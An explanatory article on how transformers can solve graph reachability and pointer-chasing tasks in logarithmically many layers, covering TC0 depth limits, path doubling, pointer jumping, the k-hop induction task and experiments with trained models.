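# Logarithmic-depth constructions for graph connectivity in transformers

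## Paths in a graph and the fixed depth of a transformer

Logarithmic-depth constructions are ways of setting the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, so that it can answer questions about long paths in a graph. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. This matters because a real transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to do all its computation before writing the next word. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, take path-finding to underlie multi-step reasoning in general. For example, if each statement is a point and an arrow runs from one statement to another that follows from it, a long deduction is a long path.

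### Graphs, and four things to ask about them

A graph consists of vertices (points) and edges, each of which joins two vertices. Edges run both ways in an undirected graph and only one way in a directed graph. A path is a sequence of edges in which each edge begins where the previous one ended, and its length is the number of edges. The distance from one vertex to another is the length of the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two vertices connected by a path. Graphs of the same size can have very different diameters. A line of 128 vertices has diameter 127, but a star with the same number of vertices and edges, in which one central vertex is joined to the 127 others, has diameter 2.

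Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from a given source vertex to a given target vertex. The answer is yes or no, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time on a balanced test. Finding the connected components of an undirected graph means grouping its vertices so that two vertices share a group exactly when a path joins them, which settles reachability for every pair at once. The shortest-path task requires finding the shortest route itself or its length.

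The remaining task is to choose the next step towards a target vertex by naming a neighbour of the current vertex that lies on the way. This suits a language model, which produces its output one token at a time. The choice needs no search when only one edge leads onward. At a fork, the right choice may depend on what lies at the far end of each branch, in which case the model has to solve something close to reachability to name a single vertex.

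"Connectivity" is properly a term for undirected graphs, where it concerns whether a path joins two vertices. Several papers, including Merrill and Sabharwal's, also use it for reachability in directed graphs.

### What one forward pass does

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in ordinary text and often just vertex numbers in graph experiments. For each token, the model keeps a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width or embedding dimension. (Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, use "width" for the product of this dimension, the number of attention heads and the number of bits per number, so widths from different papers may not be comparable.) Each vector initially encodes the token and its position. Every layer then updates all the vectors at once, first by attention and then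 by a small network that works on each token separately.

Attention is a lookup by content. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then scores token *j* for token *i* by the match between the query of *i* and the key of *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = (query of *i* · key of *j*) / √(length of the key)

The softmax function turns the scores for token *i* into positive weights that add up to 1, with weight(*i*, *j*) proportional to exp(score(*i*, *j*)). Token *i* receives the weighted average of all the values, multiplied by one more learned matrix. Token *i* is said to attend to token *j* when most of the weight falls on *j*. For example, if the query at one token encodes "an edge that starts at vertex 7" and the key at another token matches it, the first token receives the second one's value, which may hold the other end of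 the edge. Proofs often replace softmax with a rule that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, split equally if there are ties.

A layer usually has several attention heads, which are lookups that run in parallel with separate matrices, so one token can collect information from several places in a single layer. The element-wise network then combines what a token has just received with what it already held, without access to any other token. The layer adds the results to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so earlier contents can survive into later layers.

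Attention is thus the only way for information to pass between tokens, and the number of layers (the depth) sets how many exchanges can happen in sequence. A wider model can move more information in each exchange, but it does not get more exchanges.

Precision is the number of bits the model uses to store each number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) note in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this is 16 or 32 in practice, but theorists often let it grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to write down a pointer to any position in the input. For an input of a million tokens, such a pointer takes 20 bits.

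Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. In a language model, it produces one output token, computed from the vector at the last position.

Chain of thought and looping both let a transformer do more computation with the same weights. In chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens before it answers and appends each one to its input, so each token adds a forward pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, with polynomially many such tokens, idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, so its depth can grow with the input while the number of learned weights stays the same.

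### A graph as a sequence of tokens

A transformer has no built-in representation of vertices or edges, so the graph has to be written as a sequence. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, use an edge list, which gives each edge as a pair of vertex tokens. The edges 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4 become 1 2 2 3 3 4, so a graph with *m* edges takes 2*m* tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal instead use the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every vertex and a 1 wherever an edge leads from the row's vertex to the column's. A graph with *n* vertices then takes *n*² tokens, plus some more to name the source and the target.

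For a line of 128 vertices, the edge list has 254 tokens and the matrix has 16,384. The list is longer than the matrix when the graph contains nearly every possible edge. The matrix also has a token for every pair of vertices, which is a convenient place to record that a path runs from one to the other. In an edge list, the same vertex may appear at many tokens, and the order of the edges matters under a causal mask. If 2→3 comes before 1→2, the tokens for 2→3 cannot receive information from the tokens for 1→2.

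Both layouts may leave too little room for intermediate results. In that case, theorists add padding tokens, which are blank tokens at the end of the input. The model keeps a vector at each one, so they serve as working memory.

### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

The most obvious way to search is to move outwards from the source by one edge per layer. The first layer finds the source's neighbours, the second finds their neighbours, and so on. Smaller language models such as OLMo 7B have 32 layers, so they could follow about 32 edges this way, which would take them a quarter of the way along the line of 128 vertices. A wider model could hold more vertices at the frontier of the search, but the frontier would still advance by one edge per layer.

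A transformer does not have to search this way, because the token that a layer reads from may already hold results from earlier layers. But even a better scheme almost certainly cannot handle paths of every length with a fixed set of layers, such as those 32, for a reason that comes from circuit complexity theory.

A circuit here is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of its inputs are 1), and all except NOT gates can take any number of inputs. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input grows, the depth stays constant and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. Even with constant depth, these circuits can sort, and can multiply and divide long numbers.

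Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2022 that transformers of fixed depth and logarithmic precision solve only problems in TC0. As Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch it, such proofs build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then join the circuits of successive layers. Attention needs products, exponentials, a long sum and a division, which threshold circuits can compute in constant depth. Joining a constant number of these circuits keeps the depth constant. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the same bound holds when the number of bits grows polynomially with the input length, so low precision is not the main reason for the bound. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that polynomially more width or padding does not take a fixed-depth model beyond TC0 either.

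In the 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also offer an interpretation that they label speculative. A transformer handles all its tokens in parallel, which makes it practical to train at enormous scale. The same parallelism leaves it few steps that depend on one another, and any equally parallel architecture should run into similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

Directed reachability appears to lie beyond the limit. It belongs to NL (nondeterministic logarithmic space), the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory if it can guess. The machine guesses a path one vertex at a time and stores only the current vertex and the number of steps so far, which takes about 40 bits in a graph with a million vertices. Reachability is also complete for NL, which means that one can translate every other problem in the class into it. The translation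 turns each possible state of the machine that solves the other problem into a vertex, and adds an edge from one state to another if the machine can move between them in one step. The machine can answer yes exactly when an accepting state is reachable from the starting state.

A fixed-depth transformer that solved directed reachability on graphs of every size would therefore put all of NL inside TC0. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 does not contain NL, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The limit on fixed depth thus depends on a conjecture about NL as well as a theorem about TC0. For undirected graphs, it depends on the slightly stronger conjecture that TC0 does not contain L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory without guessing, because undirected reachability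 is complete for L and L lies inside NL.

As Merrill and Sabharwal note, this result is asymptotic, so it applies only once inputs are large enough and does not prevent a particular model from solving small cases. It concerns exact solutions, so a model that is right on most graphs does not contradict it. It also covers only a single forward pass, which excludes a model that reads its own earlier output, as in chain of thought. Some number of layers is enough for graphs up to any given size, but how fast that number must grow with graph size remains unsettled.

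The base-2 logarithm of *n*, log₂ *n*, is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to *n*, and it grows very slowly. It is 3 for *n* = 8, 7 for *n* = 128, and just under 20 for a million. A search that advances one edge per layer may need 999,999 layers on a line of a million vertices. If each round instead joins the paths already found into paths twice as long, 20 rounds are enough. The overhead in layers is considerable, since Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for directed graphs takes two layers per round plus another 18. For 128 vertices this comes to 32 layers, so a 32-layer model can in principle follow 127 edges, rather than the 32 it could follow at one edge per layer.

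The construction proves that suitable weights exist, given enough padding tokens, but it does not show whether training would find them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories of transformers, including TC0, with the performance of small transformers trained on single tasks and of large pretrained language models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. For example, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (parity) is in TC0, yet the small transformers failed to fit even their training data on this task.

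There are therefore two separate questions about paths in graphs: how few layers suffice with the best possible weights, and whether trained models use that few.

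## Path doubling, step by step

Path doubling, which needs only 20 rounds on a line of a million vertices, is older than transformers and easier to follow without them. It keeps a table with a yes-or-no entry for every ordered pair of vertices, recording whether it has found a path from the first to the second. In each round, whenever one known path ends where another begins, the algorithm records in the table that the combined path exists.

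### The recurrence

Let *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) stand for the entry for vertices *i* and *j* after round *l*. Two rules define the whole algorithm:

- *B*₀(*i*, *j*) holds if *i* = *j* or an edge leads from *i* to *j*.
- *B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) holds if some vertex *k* has both *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*).

Round 0 copies the edges from the input. Each entry in a later round depends only on the previous round's table, so a machine with enough processors can compute all the entries of a round in parallel.

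Induction on *l* shows that *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) holds exactly when there is a path of at most 2ˡ edges from *i* to *j*. For *l* = 0, such a path is either a single edge from *i* to *j* or, when *i* = *j*, the empty path, and *B*₀(*i*, *j*) holds in exactly these cases.

Now suppose the claim is true for *l*. If *B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) holds, then some *k* has a path of at most 2ˡ edges from *i* and another of at most 2ˡ edges to *j*. Together they make a path of at most 2ˡ⁺¹ edges from *i* to *j*. Conversely, suppose there is a path from *i* to *j* with at most 2ˡ⁺¹ edges. If it has more than 2ˡ edges, let *k* be the vertex it reaches after 2ˡ edges. At most 2ˡ edges remain, so both *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) hold. If it has 2ˡ edges or fewer, let *k* = *j*. Then *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) holds by assumption and *B*ₗ(*j*, *j*) holds because every vertex reaches itself. In both cases, *B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) holds.

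The first rule includes the clause *i* = *j* to handle that last case. Without it, round *l* would record only routes of exactly 2ˡ edges, and the table would lose the shorter ones. Eppstein and Galil (1988), in *Parallel Algorithmic Techniques for Combinatorial Computation*, describe a version published by Kučera in 1982 that adds the old table back in at every round. They point out that this addition is unnecessary once every vertex counts as reaching itself.

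A shortest path never visits a vertex twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. In a graph with *n* vertices it therefore has at most *n* − 1 edges, so ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. A graph with a small diameter needs fewer, since the table is complete once 2ˡ is at least the diameter. The line of 128 vertices takes 7 rounds and the star of the same size takes 1. If the diameter is not known in advance, the algorithm can stop after any round that leaves the table unchanged, because later rounds would repeat the same computation.

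### A chain with a dead end

The example graph is a directed chain 1→2→3→…→9 with a branch 3→10→11. It has 11 vertices, and its longest path runs from 1 to 9 in 8 edges. The table below lists the vertices that the algorithm has found reachable from vertex 1 after each round, including vertex 1 itself, and the number that a search advancing one edge per round from vertex 1 would have found.

| Round | Longest path covered | Reachable from vertex 1 | Number | Number at one edge per round |
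|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 edge | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 1 to 5, 10, 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 1 to 11 | 11 | 7 |

The slower search doesn't find vertex 9 until round 7. The difference is modest on a graph this small, and there is none at the end of round 1.

In round 2, the useful midpoint for vertex 1 is vertex 3. After round 1, the set for vertex 3 is {3, 4, 5, 10, 11}, so the join at *k* = 3 adds four vertices to the set for vertex 1, two on the chain and two on the branch. In round 3, the useful midpoint is vertex 5, whose set is now {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. Joins at 10 and 11 add nothing because the branch ends there. The general bound is ⌈log₂ 11⌉ = 4 rounds, but the fourth would change nothing.

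The jump in round 3 is possible only because the algorithm had already searched four edges ahead from vertex 5, even though the question was about vertex 1. The algorithm can't determine in advance which vertices will be useful midpoints, so it searches from all of them. A search that keeps a set for vertex 1 alone can extend it only with the original edges, so it advances one edge at a time.

### Pointer jumping

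If every vertex has exactly one outgoing edge, the algorithm does not need a set for each vertex. One pointer per vertex is enough. Let *p*₀(*i*) be the vertex that the edge from *i* leads to. Each round then replaces every pointer by the pointer found at its far end:

*p*ₗ₊₁(*i*) = *p*ₗ(*p*ₗ(*i*))

After round *l*, each pointer leads 2ˡ edges ahead. On the chain without its branch, the pointer at vertex 1 leads successively to vertices 2, 3, 5 and 9. Vertex 9 has no successor, so it points to itself, and any pointer that would overshoot the end stops there. This method is called pointer jumping or pointer doubling.

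In a graph with a million vertices, a pointer takes 20 bits, compared with a million for a set of vertices. But a pointer doesn't record the vertices it has jumped over, so when the pointer at vertex 1 leads to 9, it no longer shows that 6 lies on the way. To test whether vertex 6 is reachable, one can redirect its outgoing edge to itself before the first round. After ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds, the pointer at vertex 1 leads to 6 if and only if 6 was reachable from 1.

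Distances that are not powers of two take a combination of jumps. To move 6 edges ahead from vertex 1, follow the 4-edge pointer to vertex 5 and then the 2-edge pointer from there to vertex 7. Nisan and Bar-Yossef (1997), in *Pointer Jumping Requires Concurrent Read*, note that the technique finds the vertex *k* steps ahead in parallel time proportional to log *k*, on a machine that lets many processors read the same memory cell at once. Such simultaneous reading is useful when several vertices share a successor, because they all need its pointer in the same round. (Attention permits it too, since any number of tokens can attend to the same one.)

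Path doubling can also add up values along a chain. The last vertex starts with a count of 0 and every other vertex with a count of 1. Each time a vertex's pointer jumps, the vertex adds to its own count the count stored at the vertex it was pointing to. When all the pointers reach the end, each vertex's count is its distance from the end. Eppstein and Galil credit Wyllie with a 1979 algorithm that numbers the members of a list in much the same way, counting from the front.

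The method fails when the graph forks. In the example, vertex 3 has edges to both 4 and 10, and a single pointer can follow only one of them. If it follows the edge to 10, the pointer at vertex 1 ends up at 11 and never reaches 9.

### Squaring a matrix

For graphs with forks, the algorithm has to keep a set of reachable vertices for each vertex, which is that vertex's row of the table. In each round, it replaces the set for vertex *i* with the union of the sets for all vertices in that set. This is the same recurrence, written one row at a time.

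This recurrence is also a matrix multiplication. If the table is an *n* × *n* matrix of 0s and 1s, an ordinary matrix product multiplies entries (*i*, *k*) and (*k*, *j*) and adds the results over all *k*. With AND replacing multiplication and OR replacing addition, the product of *B*ₗ with itself is *B*ₗ₊₁. Path doubling therefore means squaring a matrix ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times. Merrill and Sabharwal use this recurrence in their transformer construction and describe it as standard.

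The same procedure works for undirected graphs if each edge is entered in both directions. The final row for a vertex then gives its connected component, and the lowest vertex number in that row can serve as a label for the whole component.

### Distances, and why reachability does not supply them

The same scheme finds shortest paths if the table holds lengths. Let *D*₁(*i*, *j*) be 0 if *i* = *j*, 1 if an edge leads from *i* to *j*, and infinity otherwise. Then double the permitted number of edges *r* in each round:

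*D*₂ᵣ(*i*, *j*) = min over *k* of [ *D*ᵣ(*i*, *k*) + *D*ᵣ(*k*, *j*) ]

After each round, the entry is the length of the shortest path that uses no more than the permitted number of edges. The proof is by the same induction as before. A shortest path of up to 2*r* edges splits into two parts of at most *r* edges, and each part must be as short as possible within that limit, because a shorter part would shorten the whole path. Edges may also have different lengths, such as road distances, provided none is negative. In matrix terms, addition replaces AND and the minimum replaces OR, so the operation is called the min-plus product.

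The finished reachability table is no substitute for this. Suppose the example also had an edge from 11 to 9. Two routes would then lead from vertex 3 to vertex 9, one of six edges along the chain and one of three edges through 10 and 11. The table would have a yes for both 4 to 9 and 10 to 9, so it would not show which route is shorter.

In a graph with cycles, knowing which vertices can reach the target may not be enough to get there. If the original example also had an edge from 5 back to 3, both neighbours of 5 (6 and 3) would have a path to 9. A procedure that moves to any neighbour from which the target is reachable could then circle through 3, 4 and 5 forever. A procedure that uses distances can always move to the neighbour nearest the target. Each step brings it one edge closer, so it cannot go in circles.

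The tables from earlier rounds give some information about length. A pair that first gets a yes in round 3 is between 5 and 8 edges apart. In the example, vertices 1 and 9 are 8 edges apart, or 5 with the extra edge from 11 to 9, and they first get a yes in round 3 in both cases. If the algorithm has kept all the tables, it can find the exact distance with a second series of rounds. Starting from vertex 1, it tries to extend the search by 4 edges, then 2, then 1, and keeps an extension only if the target is still out of range. In the original graph it keeps all three, so the target is 7 + 1 = 8 edges away. With the extra edge it keeps only the first, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The log₂ *n* tables of yes-or-no entries take up about as much memory as one table of distances, because a distance below *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits to store.

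### What the saved rounds cost

Storing reachability takes *n* bits per vertex, one for each vertex it might reach, or *n*² bits in all. In each round, the algorithm fills in *n*² entries and tries up to *n* midpoints for each, so it checks up to *n*³ pairs of known paths. The example needs 121 bits and at most 1,331 checks per round.

For 128 vertices, a round takes up to about 2.1 million checks, or 14.7 million over 7 rounds. An ordinary serial search from one end of the 128-vertex line would cross each of its 127 edges once. At a million vertices, the table takes up 125 gigabytes and a round may take 10¹⁸ checks. Path doubling needs fewer sequential steps, but it uses more memory and does more work in parallel.

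How much work path doubling wastes depends on the question. A serial algorithm also takes about *n*³ operations to solve the problem for all pairs of vertices, according to Eppstein and Galil, so path doubling does only about log *n* times as much work on that task. It wastes much more when the question concerns a single source, because it also computes the answer for every other source. Pointer jumping does far less work, updating *n* pointers per round, but its total is still about log *n* times the work of walking along the chain once.

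Reachability can be computed with fewer than *n*³ processors by treating the 0s and 1s as ordinary numbers, multiplying the matrices by a faster method and turning every positive entry of the result back into a 1. According to Eppstein and Galil, the best processor bound for multiplying matrices of ordinary numbers in 1988 was about *n*^2.376. The methods behind that bound rely on subtraction, the inverse of addition. The minimum operation has no inverse, so these methods do not carry over directly to the min-plus product.

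Filling in an entry means taking the OR of up to *n* checks, so a round counts as one step only if the machine can combine *n* results at once. If processors can combine only two results at a time, each round takes about log₂ *n* steps, and the whole algorithm takes about (log₂ *n*)². Counting rounds is reasonable for transformers because the threshold circuits described earlier have gates with any number of inputs, and an attention layer can average over all tokens.

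### Origins in memory bounds and parallel machines

The midpoint recurrence first became known as a way to save memory rather than time. Savitch (1970), in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, asked how much extra memory a machine needs if it is not allowed to guess. His test case was deciding whether a maze has a way through, which is the reachability problem. He showed that if guessing saves memory on any problem, it saves memory on this one.

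Mayr (2023), in *PSPACE and Savitch's Theorem*, describes how to solve graph connectivity without guessing. To test for a path of at most 2ˡ edges from *x* to *y*, the machine tests, for every vertex *z*, whether paths of at most 2ˡ⁻¹ edges run from *x* to *z* and from *z* to *y*. It splits each of these tests in the same way until only single edges are left. The machine stores only a few vertex numbers for each test in progress, not a table. The tests are nested at most about log₂ *n* levels deep, so this takes roughly (log₂ *n*)² bits.

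For a million vertices, the machine stores three 20-bit numbers at each of 20 levels, or 1,200 bits in total, compared with 10¹² bits for the full table. However, it discards each result and recomputes it whenever it is needed again, so it could need about 10¹²⁶ single-edge tests. Path doubling computes the same recurrence from the bottom up and saves every result.

Fortune and Wyllie (1978), in *Parallelism in Random Access Machines*, turned doubling into a way to save time when simulating an ordinary machine with limited memory on a parallel one. Their simulation gives each possible state of the ordinary machine its own processor and a pointer to the next state. In each round, every pointer is replaced with a pointer to the successor's successor. A machine with *T* bits of memory has exponentially many states in *T*, but the simulation takes only a number of rounds proportional to *T*.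 A parallel machine can therefore do in polynomial time whatever an ordinary machine can do with polynomial memory, though it may need exponentially many processors.

Hillis and Steele (1986), in *Data Parallel Algorithms*, ran the method on the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. They had at first expected linked lists to be useless on it, since reaching the ninth cell means following eight pointers. But they found that if every cell repeatedly replaces its pointer with its neighbour's, the first cell points to the last in logarithmic time. They acknowledge that others had discovered this several times before.

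## Following a single chain of pointers

Pointer jumping carries over to a transformer almost unchanged if every vertex has at most one outgoing edge. Each token stores one pointer, and in each layer a single attention head looks up the token being pointed to and fetches that token's pointer. Sanford and colleagues worked out this construction for a task in which the model must first derive the pointers from a string of symbols.

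### The k-hop task

The task builds on the induction head, a kind of attention head that finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predicts the symbol that followed it. Sanford and colleagues give the example string baebcabebdea, which ends with an a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6 and a b follows it at position 7, so the prediction is b.

The *k*-hop task repeats this step *k* times, starting each time from the symbol just reached. The second hop starts from the b at position 7. The previous b is at position 4 and a c follows it at position 5, so two hops give c. A third hop is impossible because the string has no earlier c, so the correct answer for three or more hops is a blank.

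For a string *x*, let find(*i*) be the largest position *j* ≤ *i* such that *x*ⱼ₋₁ = *x*ᵢ, or 0 if there is none. The answer at position *i* is the symbol at the position reached by applying find *k* times, starting from *i*. The model has to give this answer at every position, not just the last.

The positions are the vertices of a graph, with an edge from each position *i* to find(*i*). No edge points to the right, so a causal mask still lets each token attend to the tokens it needs.

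### The construction, layer by layer

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with a causal mask, one head per layer and constant width can solve the task in ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Constant width means the number of coordinates per token does not grow with *k* or the string length *N*. With logarithmic precision, a single coordinate can hold a pointer. The proof allows queries, keys and values to be arbitrary functions of a token's vector and position, so it limits how much information passes between tokens but not how much computation is done at each token.

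To read from a chosen position, the construction places all positions on a circle, with position *i* at the angle 2π*i*/*N*. The query encodes the angle of the desired position, and each key encodes the angle of its own position. The score is 1 for the right position and at most cos(2π/*N*) for any other. With 100 tokens, the two neighbouring positions score about 0.998, so the model must multiply the scores by a large factor before it applies softmax. A factor of 5,000 leaves about 0.01% of the weight on those two positions.

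The first two layers find the edges. In layer 1, each token copies the symbol to its left. In layer 2, each token attends to the latest position whose left neighbour matches its own symbol, and copies that position's number and symbol. The queries and keys in this layer also encode position so that attention can pick the latest match. If there is no match, the token attends to a start token in front of the string.

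Each later layer performs one round of pointer jumping, in which a token attends to the position its pointer leads to and copies the pointer stored there. The table shows this for the example string, with a dash where the chain has already ended.

| Position | Symbol | After layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | 2 | – | – |
| 7 | b | 5 | – | – |
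| 8 | e | 4 | 2 | – |
| 9 | b | 8 | 4 | – |
| 11 | e | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | a | 7 | 5 | – |

Position 11 has the longest chain, 11→9→8→4→2. In layer 3, its token attends to position 9 and copies its pointer, which leads to 8. In layer 4, it attends to position 8, whose pointer by then covers two hops and leads to 2. Four hops from position 11 therefore give the symbol at position 2, which is *a*. A model that added one hop per layer would need five layers instead of four for these four hops, and 17 instead of 6 for 16 hops.

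When *k* is not a power of two, the model uses the binary digits of *k* to choose which jumps to combine, as in ordinary pointer jumping. Each token keeps a second pointer for the answer, which starts at the token's own position. For *k* = 6 = 4 + 2, the token skips the one-hop jump because the digit worth 1 is 0. It then copies the answer pointer stored two hops away, so its own now reaches two hops. Finally, it copies the answer pointer stored four hops away, which already reaches two hops further, for a total of six.

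The stated number of layers seems to be one too low for such values of *k*. After layer 3, a token has followed at most two hops, so three hops need four layers, but the formula gives three. In the February 2024 version of the proof, the step that adds a digit uses a jump only half as long as the digit requires. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down corrects the count to ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ + 2, which is still logarithmic in *k*.

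Sanford and colleagues also show, assuming a conjecture about parallel computation, that models of limited width cannot use much less depth. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of computation on long inputs, but the construction doesn't depend on doing so. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) achieves a depth proportional to log *k* with a form of attention that takes less computation, using a width that grows more slowly than the input length.

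### What small trained models learned

To test whether training produces anything similar, Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch. The models had 2 to 6 layers and about 400,000 to 4.8 million parameters. Each input consisted of a number *k* from 0 to 16 followed by 99 random symbols from an alphabet of four, with no symbol twice in a row. In such a string, a hop goes back three positions on average, so 16 hops go back about 48. Training took 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step.

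The largest *k* that a model could handle roughly doubled with each added layer. Two-layer models learned one hop and three-layer models learned two, while models with four, five and six layers handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops. Since 16 was the largest value in training, the true limit of the six-layer model may be higher. The paper gives the threshold as ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, but the measured limits fit ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ + 2, because the paper's formula predicts that four layers are enough for seven hops and the four-layer model handled only four.

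These limits are for models with a width of 128 and four heads per layer. Doubling both numbers improved performance about as much as adding one layer, but required far more parameters (3.2 million for a wide four-layer model, compared with 1 million for a narrow five-layer model). Even the narrow models have more coordinates per token than there are tokens in the input, so they may be able to store much of the string at a single token and compute part of the answer there. The theory rules this out by assuming a small width and long inputs. Sanford and colleagues give this extra capacity as one reason why models that are too shallow still do better than chance.

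They then plotted one attention head from each layer of the six-layer model, for one string with *k* = 16, to see where the heads read from. The head in layer 1 attended to the previous token and the head in layer 2 to the position one hop away, as in the construction. The heads in layers 3 to 6 attended to positions 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, whereas the construction would read from 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away.

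A broader comparison scored how closely each head's attention matched the positions *j* hops away, using ten strings per task. In the four-layer model on four-hop problems, heads in layers 2 and 3 matched one hop and a head in layer 4 matched two. Doubling requires this pattern, because a token reaches four hops by reading a two-hop pointer from the position two hops away. On 16-hop problems, the same model got 61% of tokens wrong, and no head beyond layer 2 closely matched any number of hops. In the six-layer model, one head in the last layer matched 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops depending on *k*, so the model had learned to adapt its jumps to the task.

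The attention patterns correlate with the pointers a doubling algorithm would use. This shows where heads read from, but Sanford and colleagues did not alter the stored pointers to check whether the answers changed with them. Still, a model would be unlikely to attend to the position exactly eight hops back if it made no use of that position.

When trained on only 1,000 strings, the six-layer model instead solved three-hop problems one hop at a time, using one-hop heads in layers 4, 5 and 6. The four-layer model had such heads in only two layers and did well on two hops but poorly on three. With 3,000 training strings, models of all depths nearly matched their results with unlimited data.

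Large language models with more layers do not necessarily use more of them to follow pointers. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested models with 16 to 64 layers on short chains of pointers in small programs, and measured how many layers it took for the pointers' effects to move to the token where the model had to answer. The transfer took about seven layers regardless of the model's depth. If it had scaled with depth, it would have taken about nine more layers in a 64-layer model than in a 16-layer one.

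### Composing permutations

A permutation of five items amounts to five pointers, one for each place, so composing a sequence of permutations means following five chains at once. Merrill and Sabharwal used this as a test of how depth affects what transformers can learn. They drew the permutations from the group A5, the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. The model receives a sequence of them and must output, at every token, the composition of all permutations so far.

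A model cannot simply count how often each permutation occurs, because the order matters. For example, two permutations adapted from *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for language-model architectures, can be applied to the items ABCDE. One moves the first item to just behind the third, and the other moves the third item to the end. Applied in this order, they give BCADE and then BCDEA, but in the reverse order they give ABDEC and then BDAEC.

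Doubling works here because composition is associative, so the grouping of a product doesn't matter. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes an algorithm in which, after layer *l*, each token holds the product of the latest 2ˡ permutations. The next layer combines this with the product of the 2ˡ permutations before those, so each doubling takes one layer. A fixed number of layers is probably not enough for sequences of every length, because composition in A5 is complete for NC1, as *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) notes. NC1 is the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. Complexity theorists believe that it is larger than TC0, but this is unproven.

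Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary, non-looped transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each model they recorded the last token at which it was still at least 95% accurate, and for each depth and width they kept only the best of several training runs. With the width fixed at 512 and depths from 6 to 24 layers, the results followed the line

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

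where *d* is the depth and *n* the length the model could handle. The fit has an *r*² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. It puts the limit at about 23 permutations for 6 layers and about 310 for 24.

Width helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added about seven permutations (*n* = 7.2 log₂ *w* − 41.7, *r*² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to match the 24-layer one.

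The theory behind the experiment concerns regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Such a machine needs 60 states to track a product in A5. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers if the weights may differ for each input length *n*, and 8 layers per doubling of *n* if the model loops a fixed block. They point out that the measured 4.8 layers per doubling lies between the two constructions' rates of 4 and 8.

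The total layer counts match less well than the slopes. The construction needs 41 layers for 310 permutations and 25 layers for 23, while the trained models used 24 and 6. The trained models must therefore use a method that needs fewer layers, at least on short sequences, where a wide model may be able to combine several permutations in one layer. The fitted line cannot hold for very short sequences, since it reaches zero layers at about ten permutations. It was also fitted to seven depths that span fewer than four doublings of length, so it supports logarithmic growth only over a limited range.

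The experiment also doesn't show whether the models used doubling. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* proposes checking whether the share of tokens whose current arrangement can be read from the stored vectors doubles with every layer, as it should if a model joins blocks of permutations as described. Merrill and Sabharwal did not train a model on graph connectivity, so their construction for it remains a theoretical result.

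### Why long chains need short ones in the training data

Both sets of successful models were trained on easy examples along with hard ones. Sanford and colleagues mixed all values of *k* from 0 to 16. In the A5 task, every sequence has a correct answer at each token from the second on, so each long product comes with all the shorter ones. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that, for a related task, such a mixture can make training feasible when it otherwise would not be.

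The *k*-fold composition task alternates between two kinds of permutation of *N* elements. The input lists *k* permutations, σ₁ to σₖ. Another *k*, π₁ to πₖ, are hidden and stay the same for every input, so the model must learn them. Starting from an element *x*, the model applies π₁, then σ₁, then π₂, and so on up to σₖ. The hidden permutations represent knowledge stored in a language model's weights. For example, if a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a reader has to know that a quarterback plays football to work out when John plays.

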